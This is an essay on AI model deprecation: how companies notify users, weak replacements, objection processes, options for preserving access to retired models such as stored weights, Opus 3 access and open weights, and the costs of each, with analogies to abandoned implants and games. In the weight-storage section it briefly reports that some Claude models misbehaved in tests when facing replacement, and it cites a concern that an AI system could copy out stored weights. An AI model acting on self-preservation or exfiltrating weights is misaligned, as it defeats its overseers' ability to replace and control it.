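OpenAI emails customers who are actively using a model on its API. Anthropic emails customers with active deployments on its own API, and tells people who use Claude through a cloud provider not to rely on receiving an email. Both companies' emails go to the account holder, who may not be the person who depends on the model.

Jason Snell, a technology writer, uses one of OpenAI's text-to-speech voices to produce an audio newsletter. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would end these voices on 6 January 2027. In *OpenAI silences familiar voices*, Snell (2026) explains that he had chosen an older model because newer ones sometimes left out or invented words. He spent a week testing alternatives and settled on one from another company, ElevenLabs. He also had to build a system that transcribes each recording and checks the transcript against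 the original text.

For Snell, the notice worked. He had time to compare voices, run both systems at once and let his listeners hear the difference.

However, the email did not go to everyone who would lose a familiar voice. Listen Later, an app that reads saved articles aloud, uses the same OpenAI voices, and Snell reports that many of its users are visually impaired. OpenAI told the app's developer, who has to decide when and how to tell those users. The app's thousands of listeners may appear as a single customer in OpenAI's usage data.

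Sometimes the right person gets the email but can't act on it. In *Deprecation Notice*, a post on the help forum of the business software company Zoho, a customer copied out OpenAI's warning about the Assistants API, a service for building chatbots. The customer asked what the warning meant for people using Zoho's connection to the service. OpenAI had given a year's notice, but the customer still needed Zoho to explain whether they had to do anything.

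Mistakes in a notice can mislead even experts. OpenAI's April 2026 email included a model that the company did not intend to retire, according to *Deprecation notice*, a thread on its developer forum. Developers there also noticed that a snapshot with an October end date had already closed in March. In *The model gpt-4o-audio does not exist*, a forum member replied that some names in a later announcement matched no real model because the real names contained the word "preview". OpenAI describes some entries as families of models, which may explain the mismatch. But a developer who searched their code for the announced name could wrongly conclude that they were unaffected.

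Reminders also need to be clear. In June 2025, OpenAI emailed developers that GPT-4.5 would be removed from the API, as it had first announced in April. Some took this for a new decision, and OpenAI had to explain to VentureBeat that the email was a scheduled reminder and that the model would stay in ChatGPT. OpenAI would have avoided much of the confusion by including the original announcement date and specifying which products were affected.

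Software can deliver the warning more reliably than email. In *Expose Model Deprecation Dates Through the API*, a developer asked OpenAI to include end dates in the information its API returns about each model, so that a program could check them. OpenAI's *List models* now has a field for this. Oracle goes further and adds the retirement date to every response from a deprecated model, according to its *Get notified about model retirement dates in OCI Generative AI* (2025). Developers don't have to remember to look up the date, and their apps can show the warning to users.

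A chat app can do much the same by showing the date above every conversation with the old model. The company should also email anyone who has used the model in the past year, including those who have cancelled, because some of them may want to save their work.

### When the replacement doesn't do the job

OpenAI recommends gpt-realtime-2.1-mini as the replacement for its text-to-speech models, but Digital Matters' *The OpenAI TTS Shutdown Is January 6* (2026) explains that it does not work with the part of the API that read-aloud tools use. With the old models, a program sends text and gets back an audio file. With the new one, the program has to open a live connection and receive the sound in pieces. If a website owner changes only the model's name in the settings, the read-aloud button will stop working.

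A replacement can also accept the same requests but handle them worse. *Gpt-4o-mini-tts-2025-12-15 still truncates final sentences; 2025-03-20 is being deprecated* reports that a newer snapshot often cut off the last sentence of a recording. The API reported no error, and the author had to keep using the older snapshot. OpenAI first scheduled the older snapshot to close in July 2026, and its page later listed it as closed. By November the page gave its end date as January 2027. People who depended on the snapshot could not tell from the page how much time they had.

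More notice doesn't help users if the replacement model can't do their work. OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would retire gpt-realtime, a voice model, and recommended gpt-realtime-2.1 instead. A developer who builds telephone agents tested several newer versions and reported the results in *Gpt-realtime now shows "Deprecated"*. Version 1.5 completed about 75% of the tasks, while version 2 completed between none and 20%, with delays of up to 14 seconds. Version 2.1 did even worse. This is one developer's test of an unusually strict system, so it is weak evidence of how the model performs for most people, but more time to switch wouldn't make the replacement usable for this developer.

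GPT-6 Luna, the recommended replacement for GPT-4o on the API, costs less for the same amount of text, but by default it reasons before it answers. Digital Matters warns that this can slow answers, raise the total cost and break older software that relies on the model to operate other tools.

A useful notice would list what the company has tested and what no longer works. If the company knows of no adequate replacement for some users, it should say so and tell those users first. It should also check that people can access the new model. When GitHub retired GPT-4.1 from Copilot, administrators at some organisations had to switch on the suggested alternative before their staff could use it.

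### When objections can't change anything

In April 2025, Willison quoted Ted Sanders of OpenAI on when the company might retire o3-mini, a small reasoning model. Sanders wrote that OpenAI did not want to retire a model too early, while developers still found it valuable, and that every new model would be worse at something. He added that retirement might make sense if "the majority of developers migrate happily". OpenAI announced o3-mini's retirement a year later, with six months' notice.

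Waiting for feedback was careful, and better than setting a retirement date at launch and ignoring what happens. But most users may be happy to switch while a small group has no suitable replacement. People in that group need a way to show that their case is different before the company retires the model.

OpenAI's April 2026 email invited developers to ask on its forum about moving to another model, but did not mention objections. One person on the forum urged OpenAI to keep the old models, especially those that users had spent a long time fine-tuning. A second wondered whether a snapshot that had vanished from the list would now stay, and a third offered to ask the team. The snapshot soon reappeared on the list, and the second person wrote that they were moving to another provider.

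OpenAI reversed its decisions on GPT-4o in August 2025 and on Standard voice a month later, but only after loud protests. Researchers with an unfinished experiment, or a few hundred people who can't operate the new interface, are unlikely to attract as much attention.

A company could instead accept objections for the first 30 days of a three-month notice period, spend the next 30 reviewing them and leave the last 30 for people to prepare. It can reuse its survey questions about what people would lose. If 5,000 users of the example service respond and each response takes 20 minutes to review, ten people could finish the roughly 1,670 hours of work in about four weeks.

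The reviewers need the authority to delay the retirement, and they should publish their reasons if they refuse to delay it. They can reject an objection that only expresses a preference, but if they confirm a severe loss with no replacement, they should at least keep the model available longer for the people affected. The company must not commit the old model's hardware to another project before the review ends, because that would settle the decision in advance.

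## Keeping access open for those who need it

If a review confirms that some people would lose something they can't replace, the company can still retire the model for most users and let those people keep using it. This is preserved access, and the options range from storing a file to giving the model away.

| Option | Who it serves | Who pays | What can still go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
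| Storing the weights | Nobody yet | The company, but very little | The company may never run the model again | Anthropic, for all its released models |
| Access on request | People who apply | The company and the users it approves | Some who need the model never apply | Claude Opus 3 on the API |
| Paid or limited tier | Subscribers | Mostly subscribers | It shuts out people who can't pay | Opus 3 in the Claude app |
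| Dedicated capacity | Organisations with large budgets | The customer | Individuals can't afford it | OpenAI's API, in some cases |
| Hosting by a third party | The host's customers | The customers or a funder | The host may stop first | Amazon and Google, for Claude models |
| Releasing the weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Whoever runs the model | Nobody can take the weights back | xAI, for Grok 2.5 |

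### Storing the weights

On 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of any it uses heavily in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It gave four reasons: some users value particular models, researchers can still learn from old ones, some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, and models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. Anthropic considers the last reason the most speculative.

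Anthropic called this a "small and low-cost first step", and a rough estimate of storage costs supports that. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. At an assumed $25 per terabyte per month, storing one copy costs $600 a year. Protecting the copy from theft costs more, but the company already has to protect its current models.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomed the promise but pointed out that it would end if Anthropic ceased to exist, and suggested that the company arrange for somebody else to take over the weights in that case. He also noted that engineers have to keep a model compatible with the company's other systems. Weights stored for five years may therefore need a lot of work before anyone can use them.

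Haggstrom argues in *On model weight preservation* that Anthropic should not have made the promise. He imagines a model that turns out, months after its release, to be extremely good at designing biological weapons. Someone could steal the stored weights, or an AI system could copy them out, so the safest course might be to destroy them. This is a good argument for an exception to the promise, but a weak one against storing most retired models, which are less capable than the ones the company is selling. A reader of Haggstrom's post suggested keeping a dangerous model offline for a limited time so that safety researchers could study it.

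### Claude Opus 3

Anthropic has gone furthest in keeping access open with Claude Opus 3, which it released in March 2024 and retired on 5 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, all paid Claude users can still use the model in the app, and others can request API access. The company intends to approve requests "liberally" and encourages anyone who would find the model valuable to apply.

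This is more generous than Anthropic's first plan. A researcher who writes as Antra explains in *Economics of Claude 3 inference* that the company offered API access only through its programme for outside researchers, who had to describe a project for staff to review.

Anthropic chose Opus 3 mostly for the model's own qualities. It was the company's best-aligned model when it was released, researchers found it interesting to study, and many users and staff loved its playful, philosophical manner. As part of its approach to model welfare, Anthropic also interviews models before retiring them and tries to act on their preferences when doing so takes few resources. Opus 3 expressed a wish to keep sharing its reflections, so the company gave it a newsletter.

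None of these reasons is about what users would lose. A dull model that a few hundred people rely on to run their communication software would do badly by the same standards, because nobody would call it beloved. Opus 3 shows that a company can afford to keep at least one retired model available to subscribers, but it is a poor guide to which model to keep.

Anthropic declined to promise every model the continued access it gave Opus 3, citing the cost. It has since retired seven more models on its API (Sonnet 3.7, Haiku 3.5, Haiku 3, Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5). Its list of retirements doesn't mention continued access for any of them, but it doesn't mention the Opus 3 arrangement either.

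In the petition *Anthropic: Consider giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 Legacy Status*, some users had asked the company to keep the model until at least 29 September 2026, give 60 days' warning before retiring it, and then make it permanently available, even if only to people who paid extra. Anthropic did the first two, announcing the retirement on 30 September and ending API access 61 days later.

### Tiers for subscribers

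A paid tier is simple to run because the company already knows who its subscribers are. Users don't have to prove they need the model, and the fees cover some of the cost. But it leaves out people who need the model and can't pay.

A company can also keep a model for customers whose contracts have time left. GitHub (2026) removed Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Copilot on 1 September but exempted individual subscribers on annual plans so that they would still have a Sonnet model. This protects people who paid in advance, but not monthly subscribers who depend on the model just as much. GitHub could probably make this exception easily because Anthropic still runs Sonnet 4.6 for its own customers.

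Time-limited tiers, like the one OpenAI offers companies and universities, help people who can eventually adapt. An individual who is halfway through a book could use the same option. But a time-limited tier would only postpone the loss for someone with no adequate replacement.

### Dedicated capacity and outside hosts

OpenAI publishes no price for the dedicated capacity that some developers may be able to rent after a model's shutdown. Antra estimates that hardware for a model as large as Opus 3 would cost about $120 an hour at retail prices, or just over $1 million a year. A bank might pay that to avoid rebuilding an approved system. A novelist could not afford it, but a university consortium or a disability charity could perhaps rent capacity for its members. A charity with 5,000 members would pay $210 a year per member for the hardware, and would still need somebody to build and run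 an app.

Companies that resell models are a less reliable way to keep access. *Scheduled for Retirement*, a list from the German IT company T-Systems, gives 30 November 2026 as the last day for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic will keep until at least 24 July 2027. A reseller with many models has its own reasons to drop the less popular ones, so moving to one helps only if it has agreed to keep the model for a stated time.

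Antra proposes instead that a neutral non-profit custodian hold the weights of retired models and run the models for researchers without publishing the weights. Researchers can tolerate slow answers and queues, so Antra thinks a system built for them could cost 60% to 80% less than a commercial one. Most disabled users could not tolerate these delays, because a person who communicates through a model needs its answers at once. The custodian would also need strong security, and the developer would have to trust it with trade secrets.

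### Releasing the weights

Releasing the weights gives people the most control. A researcher can rerun an experiment years later, and no company can retire the model again. In August 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published the weights of Grok 2.5, which it had already replaced with newer models.

Most people who miss a model could not run it themselves. If Antra is right that a model like Opus 3 needs 32 specialised chips, its users would depend on another company to host it. A company probably would host it if enough people wanted it, and competition between hosts might make it cheap. But the new host would decide which safety checks to apply, and might apply none.

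Mowshowitz thinks it is unreasonable to ask Anthropic to release its weights because they would reveal so much to competitors. He thinks the company should instead keep its major models available itself, perhaps at a higher price and with slower service. Slower service suits the people who care most about a model, since they are the least likely to leave over a delay. A higher price suits them less well because, as with any paid tier, some of them may not be able to afford it.

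### What preserved access would cost

No AI company has published what it costs to keep an old model running for a small group. Mowshowitz writes that he doesn't know the cost even to the nearest order of magnitude. Hardware is the easiest part to estimate. A server with eight chips, at an assumed $2 per chip per hour, costs about $140,000 a year. That is about $28 a year for each of the 5,000 people in the example service who would lose something irreplaceable.

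The true cost is higher, partly because people don't spread their requests evenly over time. Antra simulated demand on one set of hardware that can produce about 20 answers at once. It could serve around 250 heavy users if they worked at random times, but only 75 if most were awake at the same time, and only 25 after Antra also allowed for bursts of work and shared enthusiasms. Even with 25 users, the service failed for about an hour a couple of times a week. Antra based these users on a researcher's own unusually heavy use, so the numbers are too pessimistic for ordinary subscribers, but they show why a company needs spare capacity.

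Suppose each person in the example service sends ten messages a day, each answer takes 12 seconds and peak demand is three times the average. At peak, the service would then have to produce about 20 answers at once for 5,000 people, which one server can handle, and about 208 for 50,000 people. Suppose also that the company employs three people, at $400,000 each, to maintain the model, help its users and keep its safety checks up to date.

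| Yearly cost | 5,000 people | 50,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Servers for the busiest times | $140,000 (one) | $1.54 million (eleven) |
| One spare server | $140,000 | $140,000 |
| Staff | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Total | $1.48 million | $2.88 million |
| Per person | $296 | $58 |

If the model needed 32 chips instead of eight, the totals would be $2.3 million and $7.9 million. The company may also give up profit, because it could earn more by using the same chips for heavily used new models than for a little-used old one. Antra estimates this loss at $120,000 to $170,000 for each 32-chip set, apparently per month, compared with about $25,000 to rent the set at a discount. When chips are scarce, the lost profit could be the largest cost.

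For a small group, staff cost far more than hardware. Serving ten times as many people therefore only about doubles the total cost, although a larger group would need somewhat more support. A company that has decided to keep a model for 5,000 people has little reason to be strict about admitting a few thousand more.

Preserving access for the 50,000 worst-affected users of the example service avoids 3.4 million units of loss, which raises the net gain from retirement from 1.145 million units to 4.545 million before hosting costs. Full retirement saves $10 million a year. If everyone else's gain comes entirely from those savings, spending $2.88 million of them on preserved access reduces that gain by about 1.44 million units. The net gain is then 3.1 million units, more than two and a half times the net gain from full retirement.

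This calculation assumes that the company can find the right 50,000 people, which is much harder than renting twelve servers.

### Applying for a restricted model

Companies also use applications to decide who can use a new model. Anthropic does this with Claude Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version of Fable 5.2 for cybersecurity and biomedical organisations.

Most of the people left out don't belong to an institution. A freelance security tester may do the same work as an employee of a large firm but has no organisation to vouch for them. A parent who reads research papers about a child's rare disease doesn't work in biomedicine. Fable's safeguards may block legitimate questions from either of them.

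Anthropic's plan for scientists restricts access in a similar way. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, only the head of a research group, or someone of equivalent rank, at an academic or non-profit institution can sign up, and they can then add the rest of the lab. Any researcher can apply separately for up to $50,000 in credits per project. But the Fable models block professional questions about biology and drug development, so even with the plan and the credits, biologists and chemists had to use Opus models, while physicists could use Fable.

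When a company retires such a model, its users may not all have access to the same replacement. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down a preview of GPT-5.5 for cybersecurity work on 1 February 2027. It recommends the most capable cybersecurity model "available to you" as a replacement, which depends on what OpenAI has approved each customer to use.

Strict screening makes sense here because approving the wrong person could help an attacker. The company can make it fairer to freelancers by letting a professional body vouch for them, or by approving a single project instead of requiring an employer. Screening for an old chat model should be less strict, because the worst result of approving someone who doesn't need it is usually a slightly higher bill.

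### When the provider fails

Users who keep access still depend on the company that provides it, and the history of two other products shows how badly that can turn out. One was the Argus II, an implant that gave some sight to people blinded by an inherited disease of the retina. The EU approved it in 2011 and the United States in 2013. The sight was crude, but *Brain-computer interface commercialization* describes a patient who could see the stripes of a pedestrian crossing again.

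Its maker, Second Sight, was losing money, stopped production in 2019 and dismissed much of its staff in March 2020. *Orphan medical devices* reports that this left 300 to 350 patients without maintenance or software updates. Science Friday reports that one woman was about to walk downstairs when she heard her implant beep, and then the patches of light and dark disappeared. Terry Byland, who has implants in both eyes and had been a spokesman for the technology, learned only second-hand that the company had abandoned it.

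Patients had no assured support until 2023, when a corporate deal led to limited help, including replacement parts from leftover stock. Cortigent, which inherited the implant, had seven employees at one point, according to MedTech Dive, and acknowledged that the original layoffs had made it harder to support patients. *Orion Cortical Implant Finds Yet Another Home* (Koff, August 2026) reported that Second Sight's technology for a later implant seemed to be changing owners again.

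The 350 customers, very few by ordinary business measures, had each undergone surgery and trained their brain to use the device, and they could not switch to a competitor. Sandberg, in *Your eyes will be discontinued*, discusses the ethicist Joseph Fins's principle of non-abandonment, under which those who run and fund implant trials owe patients continuing care and must pay for it. Sandberg points out that a bankrupt company can't keep such a promise. He suggests giving patients a legal right to the technical information needed for repairs, and building devices on open standards that can outlast their makers.

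Losing a chatbot is rarely as serious as losing one's sight, and nobody needs surgery to change models, but the promise has the same weakness. Anthropic has promised to preserve weights for its own lifetime, and Opus 3's users have no assurance of access even for that long. While it is solvent, a company could set money aside to keep a model running after a bankruptcy. Running the example service's old model for 5,000 people for three years would cost about $4.4 million. It would also require a custodian that already had a copy of the weights and permission to use them.

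Moxie, a talking robot for children, is an example of what happens when a company makes these arrangements late. In December 2024 its maker, Embodied, ran out of money and told customers that the robots would probably stop working within days, according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024). Parents who had paid hundreds of dollars had to explain to their children why a companion was, in effect, dying. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* reported that some parents offered to pay much higher fees and others suggested that Embodied publish the technology.

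Former members of Embodied's technical team then developed OpenMoxie, a program that lets families run the robot from their own computer. OSnews' *The Moxie child support robot gets new lease on life* reported that the company would also publish the source code. This was far better than leaving families with a robot that didn't work, but it was easiest for technically confident families to use. *OpenMoxie Release* told families to install a particular update beforehand and said there was no customer support, only a Reddit group and a video.

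It also moved responsibility for safety to the parents. HotHardware's *AI Robot Maker Pulls The Plug Forcing Children To Deal With Loss* describes a filter on remote servers that had checked whether each conversation was suitable for children. A family that runs its own server has to make sure it has an equivalent. The same would be true of anyone who ran a released chatbot at home.

### The Stop Killing Games campaign

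Video-game players have tried to make publishers legally responsible for preserving access to their games. In 2024 the publisher Ubisoft shut down the servers that its racing game The Crew needed to run, so people who had bought the game could no longer play it. The campaign that followed, Stop Killing Games, collected more than 1.29 million signatures for a European citizens' initiative, a petition that the European Commission must answer.

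The organisers asked for less than many AI users do. They wanted publishers to leave each game playable without further help, for instance by letting players run their own servers. They didn't ask publishers to run old games for ever or to give up their copyright, and they limited the demand to future games so that publishers could plan for it from the start.

On 16 June 2026, the European Commission declined to propose such a law. Its *On the European Citizens’ Initiative (ECI) ‘Stop Destroying Videogames’* (2026) concludes that the duty "would not be proportionate", saying it could expose trade secrets, add costs for an industry that had been laying off staff, and leave players less safe on servers that no publisher looks after. The Commission instead plans to discuss a voluntary code of conduct with the industry. Its *Commission will engage with industry following European Citizens' Initiative*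 (2026) adds that players may be entitled to a partial refund.

Consumer groups had told the Commission that people mainly want to keep their games, not get refunds. They also pointed out that some single-player games contact a server only to check that the player bought the game, so keeping them playable would cost very little. The Commission's reasons are much weaker for those games than for large online ones, and it could have proposed a narrower duty.

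California came closer to passing a law. *Stop Killing Videogames* (Rodriguez-Amat, 2026) explains that the state's Protect Our Games Act would have required publishers to keep games usable for three years after the last sale. When they closed a game, they would also have had to offer an offline mode or allow community servers unless security or legal reasons made this impossible. According to LegiScan's *CA AB1921* (2026), the state Assembly passed the bill by 43 votes to 16, but it failed in a Senate committee on 29 June, with four members in favour, three against and four not voting. The committee agreed that it could reconsider the bill.

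AI users would find it harder to win such a law. A player usually has most of the game on their own machine, whereas a ChatGPT user has none of the model. The Commission's worries about trade secrets and safety also apply more strongly to a model's weights than to a game server. They barely apply to a tier the company hosts itself, which reveals no trade secrets and keeps the company's safety checks in place. EU consumer law already gives companies some reason to offer such a tier at no extra cost.

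AI companies could still copy the campaign's idea of planning the ending in advance. Before launching a model, a company could decide who can use it after retirement and for how long. It could then avoid building the model into products in ways that make it expensive to keep.

### Whether old models are too dangerous to keep

OpenAI describes its newer models as safer than the ones it retires, and people will keep finding ways to misuse an old model after its developers have moved on to newer ones. If the company keeps an old model available, it can still put newer crisis detectors and filters around it, admit only adults, and contact every user if it finds a problem. The cost of keeping access open should include this safety work.

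The smaller group that keeps access may be at greater risk, though. People who ask to keep a companion model are likely to be the most attached to it, and some may be unwell. Suppose the model contributed to serious harm for one in 1,000 of its original 500,000 users each year, or 500 people. If the rate were three times as high among the remaining 50,000, the model would contribute to serious harm for 150 people a year. That is a large reduction, but the company would now be knowingly offering the model to people it was more likely to harm. It should offer them support as well as access, and close the tier if the safeguards don't work.

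Sometimes no safeguard will be good enough, as critics would say of GPT-4o. The company could then end all personal conversations with the model but still let researchers use it. Researchers who run scripted tests aren't turning to the model for comfort, and they may discover what went wrong.

### How many exceptions a company can afford

Anthropic has good reason to worry about the cost of keeping old models, because if a company keeps one for a small group, the users of the next will ask for the same. Suppose the example service retires ten models a year and keeps each one for 50,000 people. After ten years it would be running 100 old models for about $288 million a year, almost 3% of its $10 billion revenue.

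Time limits control most of the growth. If preserved access lasted three years, the service would never run more than 30 old models, at about $86 million a year. If reviewers found severe losses without a replacement for only one model in five, it would run no more than six, at about $17 million. The company could renew access when it expired if people still had no alternative. It should also keep testing new models with them, because finding a replacement that works for them is the best way to end the exception.

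Publishing the criteria also helps. Otherwise, users may conclude from Opus 3 that they can save a model by showing how much they love it, and rewarding the loudest campaign will encourage others.

### People who don't apply

Access by request favours people who know that the option exists and can describe their needs persuasively. Someone with a severe language disorder may need the retired model's help to write the request, and someone who is grieving or ashamed of having an AI companion may not want to explain their need to a stranger. If half of the 5,000 people in the example service never applied, they would lose 1.25 million units in total.

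Careful screening is also poor value. In the worked example for 50,000 people, the hardware costs about $34 per person a year. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour and spends 20 minutes on each application, each decision costs $20, more than half the cost of giving that person access for a year. Someone wrongly refused could lose 500 afternoons.

The company should therefore approve ordinary requests automatically and have reviewers check only large or risky ones. Antra suggests a similar system for researchers, with open sign-up at normal prices, a limit of about five requests a minute and a waiting list that admits 100 to 200 people a week. That limit is more than enough for conversation but rules out some experiments. Antra describes one whose 80,000 requests would occupy a whole set of hardware for 13 hours. A waiting list for disabled users would need to admit urgent cases first.

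If too many people sign up, the company can ask them to confirm every few months that they still want the model, which should remove those who were only curious. It should send a reminder and leave time to reply, because a person in hospital may miss the first message. The form can be a few multiple-choice questions in every language the service supports, and people should be able to answer by voice. A carer, teacher or disability organisation should also be able to apply on someone's behalf.
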